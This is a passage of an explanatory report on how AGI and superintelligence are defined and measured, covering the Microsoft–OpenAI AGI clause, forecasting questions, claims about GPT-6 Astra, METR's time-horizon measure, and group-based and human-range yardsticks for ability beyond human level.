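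The human standards vary in quality. For ImageNet, the "untrained" level is the median of just five people, who got between 74% and 89% of the images right. Most of the tasks are games, and a list of tasks on which machines did well can't show how often they stall on others. AI Impacts, on the same page as the checkers history, put robots' handling of objects at the clumsy end of the human range for some tasks. The histories are good evidence that human level isn't a barrier in every task, but they don't settle what will happen to general ability.

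### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, says in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He thinks this view is parochial. On his wider scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, and the line continues far to the right.

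AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects a common argument that the human range is narrow. The argument is that human brains have nearly the same design, so the step from the least to the most intelligent person must be small, and AI should cross it almost at once. One problem, which *The range of human intelligence* explains, is that some differences between people may come from harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't show that the intact machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve.

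AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, checkers and Go, which also suggests that the range is not narrow, at least in those games. Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range.

The width of the human range doesn't tell us how much room there is above it. People could differ enormously and still all be far below what is possible, or differ only slightly and be close to a limit. AI Impacts says its argument doesn't address how far intelligence could extend above human level. Yudkowsky's drawing depicts plenty of room above humans but isn't evidence that the room exists.

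It may also be a mistake to rank every mind on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially, or be plotted on an axis at all, unless systems can be put in a linear order from less to more intelligent. Without such an order, "the limit of intelligence" has no single meaning, and we can only ask about the limits of particular abilities. The limit for checkers is perfect play, but nobody knows the limits of most useful abilities.

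### Why a plateau near human level looks unlikely

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off around human level, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted as well as single ones. Their main reason is that digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. Engineers can speed them up, enlarge their working memory, move them to better hardware and copy them along with everything they have learned. Copies can also share experience directly, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

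If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. Each AI system that can run today could then run as 10 billion copies, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if each copy were no more capable than one person, millions of them could divide up a large project, as a company's employees do.

The mention of collectives weakens the claim about individual systems. A million human-level workers may achieve what no individual could, even though each remains at human level. Genewein and colleagues list it as an open question which problems a larger group would solve better, and they note that giving a single current model more time to think soon stops helping.

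Besides new concepts, feedback and harder research, they discuss four other frictions:

- **Data.** AI companies may run out of good human text to train on later this decade. Simulations and AI-generated data could replace it, but models can get worse when they train carelessly on their own output.
- **Resources.** Investment, energy and chip production may not keep up. If the growth in spending stopped, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.
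- **Methods.** Large neural networks trained mainly to predict data may never learn continuously or plan reliably enough, in which case further progress would need a new approach.
- **Deliberate slowdown.** Accidents, public opposition or regulation could hold development back, though competition between companies and countries pushes the other way.

Only some of these frictions are specific to human level. A shortage of human text, a reliance on human concepts and the limits of human graders could plausibly keep AI near the level of the people it learns from. Regulation or a shortage of energy or money could stop it at any level. Genewein and colleagues don't rule out that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade, possibly before AGI.

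Some limits also apply to every system, but none of them lies at the level of a well-educated adult or the best human expert. Signals can't travel faster than light, computing takes energy, and many experiments have to run in real time. Even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to search. The theory of universal intelligence also describes a maximum, though no computer could reach it.

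Whether AI stops near human level depends on facts about training data, feedback, computing and research. A score that ends at human level doesn't measure any of these. Once a system scored 100%, the score would stay there whether progress stopped the next day or systems kept improving for another twenty years.

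## Human-anchored definitions in contracts, forecasts and announcements

A definition of AGI that stops at human level suits decisions that depend only on whether AI has reached that level. If a contract ends when AI matches people, it ends whether the system is slightly better than people or far better. Stopping there also makes agreement easier, because nobody has to work out how to grade abilities that no person has.

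Companies, forecasters and executives all use human-anchored definitions to mark when AI reaches human level. Some of them also want to know things that a threshold can't measure, such as how much money a system could earn or how far AI has come since passing it.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to The Information, OpenAI's board would decide whether that had happened, and Microsoft's executives didn't worry much about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says however that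 some of the executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse it.

The only public definition at the time was in OpenAI's Charter. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the Charter's standard, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI's executives reportedly also discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a single skill, when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

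In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) listed what would depend on the panel's verdict. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process still stood. Two months later they signed new terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced without mentioning AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
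|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not in the announcement |

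The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, seemed to confirm this in September 2026, telling reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*).

### What a trigger needs from a definition

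A contract that depends on AGI needs a definition that both sides have fixed in advance. Aguilera Briones argues that without one, nobody can settle whether AGI has been reached, and that a usable definition also requires knowing who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can check it from outside, and who may change the wording later.

The original clause did badly on these questions. OpenAI's board would have decided whether OpenAI could stop sharing its technology. The 2025 panel removed that conflict of interest, but Microsoft's announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply, the evidence it would need or the names of its members.

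Accountants can measure profit, which makes the profit test look more exact than the Charter's wording. But the reported test refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so a panel might have had to predict prices, costs and competition years ahead. Profit also depends as much on the business as on the AI. If two companies had identical models and one gave its model away, only the other might pass. METR mentions a similar definition based on 10% growth in world GDP, which would also depend on how quickly people adopted the technology. Neither test measures what a system can do, though both can extend past human level because profits and growth can keep rising.

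Once a contract's trigger condition is met, it should also stay met. AI's share of spending would be a poor choice because it can fall as AI gets cheaper, and it would make little sense for revenue sharing to stop or restart whenever that share crossed the threshold.

None of these requirements involves measuring how far a system is above the AGI threshold. Microsoft wanted access to models built after AGI, so it and OpenAI had to plan for that period. They used a date, 2032, rather than a level of ability. Their 2026 terms rely on dates and a payment cap throughout, which are much easier to check than whether a system is AGI.

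### What forecasters are predicting

The forecasting site Metaculus has two much-quoted questions on AGI, one about a "weakly general" system and one about the "first general AI system". For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about a third standard. It surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Metaculus dates below come from its question list in July 2026, and the institute's come from a survey in April and May.

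| Question | What the AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Pass a text-based Turing test; get 90% on questions about what ambiguous words refer to; reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics; explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound; assemble a model car from instructions; average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | October 2032 |
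| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Each Metaculus question requires a single system to meet all its conditions, and the forecast is for when somebody will have built, tested and publicly announced that system. AI could have the abilities required for the weak version well before the question resolves, if no company tests a system on an old Atari game under the right conditions. The weak version also requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

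The standards also can't be neatly ranked by difficulty. The institute's standard is far more demanding for office work, since an AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers but only the average translator would fail. But it excludes jobs that are mainly physical, so an AI could meet it without being able to build a model car.

The institute's dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and 2050 is the middle date if it happens. This implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though combining medians is only approximate. The experts therefore expect AGI to become more likely than not only after 2050.

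The 22-year gap between 2028 and 2050 probably comes from both the definitions and the forecasters. The two Metaculus dates are about four years apart, and most of that difference probably reflects the criteria, because both dates come from the same site and from crowds of similar size, around 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The three years between the institute's two groups reflect the people, because both groups answered the same question. The remaining 15 years, from Metaculus's date for a general system to the superforecasters' date, reflect both. The definitions probably account for a large part of those years, since beating top professionals everywhere is much harder than passing four tests, but finding the exact share would require asking the same people all three questions.

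Wording can shift a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the date for full automation of labour was 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet the second date is 69 years later. A forecast for "AGI" therefore means little without the definition it uses.

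None of the three questions covers what happens after AI reaches its threshold. A forecaster who expects AI to stall just above that level and one who expects superintelligence a month later can give the same date. Metaculus has a separate question about the number of months between its weakly general system and the first superintelligent one. Because the count starts at the weak standard, it would include time spent reaching ordinary professional ability, so the answer would mix progress below human level with progress above it.

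### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

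Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang sells the hardware that OpenAI trained the model on, so he had an obvious interest in making the claim. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

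Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The evidence is patchy. The comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Other proposed abilities haven't been tested directly on Astra.

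The existing results vary a lot. Astra nearly reached the maximum on FrontierMath Tier 4, but OpenAI reports 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI. The society also distinguishes Astra from a stronger internal model that, according to OpenAI, produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped formalise and check that proof but didn't produce it. Whether the achievement counts depends on whether the claim is about one system or everything a company has built.

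Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

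Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had already helped to write a more modest definition based on a well-educated adult. The objection to the list is fair, since hardly anyone could do eight of the ten tasks, but it doesn't make Huang's claim any stronger. The list sets too high a standard, but people can at least check whether an AI meets it.

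Part of the confusion is that people use "AGI" for different levels of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google already counted the leading language models as AGI in 2023. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he says that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call ASI. In his view, AGI existed before Astra, so Astra couldn't have brought it about.

### Tracking AI past the line

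By September 2026, declaring AGI had almost no contractual consequences. Under the October 2025 terms, the panel would have reviewed a formal declaration by OpenAI, and the revenue share would have ended if the panel verified it. After the April change, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without affecting payments between the two companies. The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI changed the contract in order to make the claim.

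Huang had made the same claim in March 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved (Fortune, 2026). He was using Fridman's test, which was whether an AI could start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion. By the time he repeated the claim in September, the best ARC-AGI-3 score with a general-purpose setup had risen from 0.5% to 62.7%, but anyone who followed only the announcements would have missed that change.

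This loss of detail is harmless in a contract, but people who manage risk need the detail. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported that OpenAI therefore delayed the release for more safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

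The next model to cross the threshold will get the same label, even if it finds ten times as many weaknesses in a tenth of the time. OpenAI would then need to know whether the safeguards that worked for Astra would also work for its successor, which the label doesn't indicate. Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with a date because they only had to agree on when payments would end, but a safety team needs a measurement because its choice of safeguards depends on what the model can do.

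## People as a unit of measurement: long tasks, large groups and the human range

People can serve as a unit for measuring AI that exceeds human ability, just as horsepower measures engines stronger than a horse. The main candidate units are the time a person needs for a task, the number of people needed to match a machine, and the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one.

### How METR measures task length

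METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, and METR posts newer results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR measures a task's length by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to finish it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person finishes in 10 hours and another in 40, the task's length is √(10 × 40) = 20 hours.

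An AI model then attempts the same tasks, several times each, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

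P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, whatever k is, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a four-hour task, 50% on a 16-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is four hours. If k were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only one hour. A model with a long 50% horizon may therefore still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

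The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

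The formula sets no upper limit on h. Each task is pass or fail, so a model gets no credit for a better solution than the task requires, but it can show further progress by passing longer tasks. The unit also lets researchers compare models that have no useful test in common. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that GPT-2 struggled to produce a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet can write complex programs. Both models still appear on METR's graph.

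The values below for the first four models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
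| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, doubling about every four and a half months. On a test capped at the human standard, all six models would have had the same score if GPT-4 had already matched that standard.

GPT-5's horizon is 3.6 hours in the table but was about 2.3 hours on the earlier set of tasks. METR reports that its new estimates generally fall within the margins of error of the old ones, which shows how wide those margins are.

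### When the tasks run out

Claude Mythos Preview's result is a lower bound because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the larger set take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the earlier set. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also didn't consider its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

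A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an evaluator has 31 tasks that all take people 16 hours, and assumes that k = 1. The formula then gives

h = 16 hours × (tasks solved / tasks failed)

| Tasks solved, out of 31 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 | 15 hours |
| 17 | 19 hours |
| 28 | 149 hours |
| 30 | 480 hours |
| 31 | No finite value |

Two more solved tasks add about four hours to the horizon in the middle of the table but more than triple it near the end. A single broken task could have the same effect. METR fits its curve to tasks of every length, so its estimates don't vary this much, but they too become less certain as failures become rare.

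They also become more sensitive to statistical details. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 14.5 hours before the correction. The table's values for the first four models also predate it, so the most recent of them are probably somewhat too high.

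Fixing this by adding longer tasks is expensive, because each attempt by a person at a month-long task costs a month's pay, and a good average needs more than one attempt. METR had no reliable human times for some of its tasks, so it relied on experts' estimates or on how long people took while checking that the task worked.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It wants tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem.

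METR published an update to its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, and includes an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. These lengths are also estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

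Running out of tasks in the spring was a problem with that set of tasks, and METR could measure longer tasks by building another. Human working time fails as a unit only when tasks become too long for people to finish. A task that needs 100,000 hours of connected work would take one person 50 years at 2,000 hours a year, and hardly anyone would finish it. Experts could still estimate how long it would take, but they would have no completed attempts to check their estimates against.

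A task that no person can do has no human completion time. If an evaluator asked mathematicians how long they would need to prove a theorem that only a machine has proved, they might reasonably say they never could. Recording the task's length as infinite would make the curve impossible to fit, and leaving the task out would remove the kind of result that shows the machine is ahead.

### Whose hours?

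How much work gets done in an hour depends on who is doing it. METR times people who are good at their jobs but new to the task, so it compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the project would usually be faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. In that case, a model with a 40-hour horizon by METR's measure would have a four-hour horizon if the expert's times were used instead.

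METR's time horizons also depend on how it averages human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and objected that METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed. If two people finish in 10 and 40 hours and a third gives up after 60, the task still counts as 20 hours long, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

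The doubling time is much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is expected because if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also double, and the newest horizon would still be the same number of doublings above the oldest.

The errors don't cancel if they depend on how long the task is. For instance, METR's strongest testers may have attempted its hardest tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than if the people who timed the easy ones had done them, and AI would seem to be improving more slowly than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

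Results from inside AI companies suggest that a time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

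By that measure, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks that take people a few hours, not a week. The gap is even larger at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that agents reach that rate on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's measurements are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, he finds.

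Naam's conclusion that the famous charts are wrong about the real world is too strong as a criticism of METR, which says on its results page that its tasks are cleaner than most work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work. If an expert on the job is ten times as fast as METR's testers, that difference in speed could also explain much of the gap. The remaining factor of three or four probably comes from unclear goals, missing context and results that are hard to check. His comparison is still a good reason not to assume that an AI that can do "a week of human work" on METR's tasks can do a week of work in an office.

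METR's newest results support him on this point. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person might need only a few days to design a good test, so a model can complete programming work that would take a person a week and still fail at a shorter job that needs more judgment.

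Even on one kind of work, a model's time horizon depends on whether it can write out its reasoning before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks that Astra has nearly saturated. This figure and the working week are both in units of human time, but they measure different things about the same model.

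### Large groups

Some work takes too long for any individual, so a natural next unit is a group. Genewein and colleagues characterize ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system must also be at least ten times faster, so it would get a year at most. It must do this on virtually all tasks of human interest.

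A bigger group isn't always better, so Genewein and colleagues mean the best result that a large group recruited from all of humanity could achieve, even if the group does best by leaving the problem to one brilliant member.

How long METR's trend would take to reach this standard depends on whether we measure the group's work by its total hours or by its longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose the group has 20,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years. Together they work 400 million hours, or 10 million working weeks. Going from a one-week horizon to 10 million weeks would take about 23 doublings, or seven years at 3.6 months each. But the people work at the same time, so the longest chain of dependent steps they can complete is ten years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching that from one week would take only nine doublings, or less than three years.

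Neither figure is a forecast of ASI. They differ so much because a time horizon and a group's working hours measure different things. METR deliberately excludes tasks that people could easily divide up, and dividing up work is a group's main advantage.

The standard is also a threshold, so a system that narrowly beats the 20,000 experts and one that would beat 20 million both count as ASI. An evaluator could turn it into a scale by estimating how large a group it takes to match each system. Suppose it takes 100 experts to match System A and 10,000 to match System B. B matches 100 times as many people as A, but it doesn't necessarily produce 100 times as much. If a group's output rises with the square root of its size, B produces ten times as much as A. If adding people beyond the first 1,000 doesn't increase output, no group of any size can match a system that does slightly better than 1,000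 people.

Groups of this size are also far too expensive to hire for a test, so evaluators would have to rely on history, such as how long a research field took to solve a problem. But if people have already solved a problem, a current AI system has probably read the solution during training. Nobody knows how long the group would need for an unsolved problem.

OpenAI's five levels, which it shared with employees in 2024, also end with a group. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, lists them as follows:

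- Level 1: chatbots that can hold a conversation
- Level 2: "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools
- Level 3: agents, which can take actions
- Level 4: AI that can help with invention
- Level 5: AI that can do the work of an entire organization

Goldman points out that neither AGI nor ASI appears in the list, and asks whether AGI would come at Level 4, Level 5 or some later level. Level 5, the last in the list, goes beyond the individual to the organization, but it covers AI that could replace a bakery with three employees as well as AI that could replace a company with 300,000.

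### A standard that moves

People become more capable as their tools improve, so every human unit changes over time. Fixing the technology at 2010 addresses this problem. Suppose a group of experts could solve 100 problems in a decade with the tools of 2010, and an AI system could solve 300. If the experts then get better software, including AI assistants, and can solve 250, the system's lead shrinks from 200% to 20%, although the system hasn't changed.

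Time horizons have the same weakness. If new software lets people do a ten-hour task in one hour, a model that can do the task has a ten-hour horizon under the old timing but a one-hour horizon under the new timing. METR's measurements are comparable over the years only if METR keeps the old human times or times people again under the old conditions.

Ten years with 2010 technology would also not be enough for the experts to build an ASI and hand it the task, which is one reason Genewein and colleagues chose this limit. Specifying 2010 makes the comparison better defined than one with "humans" of no particular date, but even harder to carry out, because experts today cannot easily set aside what they have learned since then.

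Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. On this definition, a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. An evaluator would compare two results:

gain from people = (result of system and people together) − (result of system alone)

and the system would qualify once the gain was close to zero. People can use whatever tools they like here, because better tools make the group more useful and so make the test harder for the system to pass. Genewein and colleagues think this could be a much higher bar than their main definition, since people with AI tools may be able to add something for a long time.

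They prefer their main definition, partly because the word "obsolescence" is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could contribute no mental work to what a powerful ASI does, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

The gain from human help also stops measuring progress once people can't improve a system's results. It is then zero, and stays at zero even if the system gets a thousand times better. The gain can also be zero because the task leaves no room for improvement. People add nothing to a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses, but nobody would call that program superintelligent, so the definition has to apply to general ability.

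### The human range as a ruler

People differ from each other, and that difference can be a unit too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses it to define ASI. An ASI has to be ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task. (The project describes other milestones by how much AI speeds up research.)

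If M is the median professional's result on a task, B is the best person's and A is the AI's, the AI's lead in units of the human range is

r = (A − B) / (B − M)

An AI that equals the best person has r = 0, and an ASI needs r to be at least 2. The ratio can keep rising past 2, so it could in principle distinguish an AI that has just become an ASI from one with r = 50. This makes it clearly better than a percentile, which would be 100% for both.

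Suppose the median professional takes 40 hours to write a program and the best person in the world takes 10. How fast an ASI has to be depends on how the evaluator scores the task.

| Scale | Median professional | Best person | ASI needs | Time that allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved, compared with 40 | 0 | 30 | 90 | −50 hours |
| Programs per 40-hour week | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 hours |
| Doublings of speed | 0 | 2 | 6 | 37.5 minutes |

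Suppose the median person takes 40 hours to write a program, the best person takes 10, and an ASI must lead the best person by twice as much as the best person leads the median. Measured in hours saved, the best person leads by 30 hours, so the ASI would have to lead by another 60. That is impossible, because it would have to finish 50 hours before starting. Measured in programs per week, the ASI would have to finish in four hours. Measured in doublings of speed, it would have to finish in 37.5 minutes, because the best person is four times as fast as the median and the ASI has to be 4 × 4 = 16 times as fast as the best person.

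All three scales rank the median professional, the best person and any machine in the same order, and differ only in how far apart they place them. An AI that writes the program in two hours is an ASI at this task on one scale and well short of ASI on another, and no experiment with the AI could show which scale is right.

Percentages have the same problem. If the median doctor diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the best doctor 99%, an ASI would have to diagnose 117% correctly. On a logarithmic scale of errors, the best doctor makes a tenth as many mistakes as the median doctor, and an ASI would have to make a hundredth as many as the best doctor, or one mistake in 10,000 cases.

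Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no scale exists on which each extra point is the same increase in ability. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another. Lewis doubts that they can show how much better, or how many times better, because a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

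To say that one gap is twice another using the human range, an evaluator needs a way to compare the sizes of gaps at different places on the scale, which Lewis says is missing. Time horizons partly avoid this problem, since ten hours is twice five hours. But a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as able, and going from five hours to ten isn't necessarily as big an advance as going from five minutes to ten.

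People can often agree on a scale for one practical purpose, such as cutting the cost of diagnosis. An employer who pays by the hour might choose programs per week. But the AI Futures Project's definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks, so it would need a sensible scale for each of them.

Who counts as the best person also matters more than it does for a simple threshold, because an ASI has to be three times as far above the median as that person is. If ability follows a normal curve, an ASI has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median in a profession of a thousand people and 14.4 in a profession of a million. In a task where practically everyone does equally well, the range is tiny, so an AI needs only a tiny lead. For example, an AI could qualify as an ASI at reading thermometers while being little more useful than a person with good eyesight.

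### Speed, numbers and quality

The best unit depends on what makes an AI superior. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together achieve far more than any existing organization. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares this difference in intelligence to the one between people and chimpanzees.

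Time horizons largely ignore speed. A model that finishes a ten-hour task in a minute gets the same credit as one that takes nine hours, as long as both finish within the limits of the test. METR says that AI agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete, but this doesn't affect their horizons. A copy of a good engineer's mind that ran a thousand times as fast could do years of work in a day, yet it would succeed at roughly the same tasks as the engineer would with enough time. To measure its advantage, an evaluator would have to record how long it takes.

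Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI has a separate speed requirement, the factor of ten. The size of the group captures what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. Their definition allows an ASI to be millions of copies working in parallel, so a system can pass without any one copy being better than a human expert. Under METR's rule against easily divided tasks, such a collective might get no credit for the number of copies. A thousand copies would finish a thousand one-hour problems in the time one copy takes to finish one, but METR would still count this as a one-hour task.

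The human range can measure a lead in speed, as in the programming example, or in quality, as in the diagnosis example, where the evaluator scores how often the answer is right. It can also measure how far a result surpasses the best person's, such as a drug that cures more patients or a bridge that needs less steel. The other two units, hours and group size, can do this only if people could eventually produce equally good work with more time or more colleagues.

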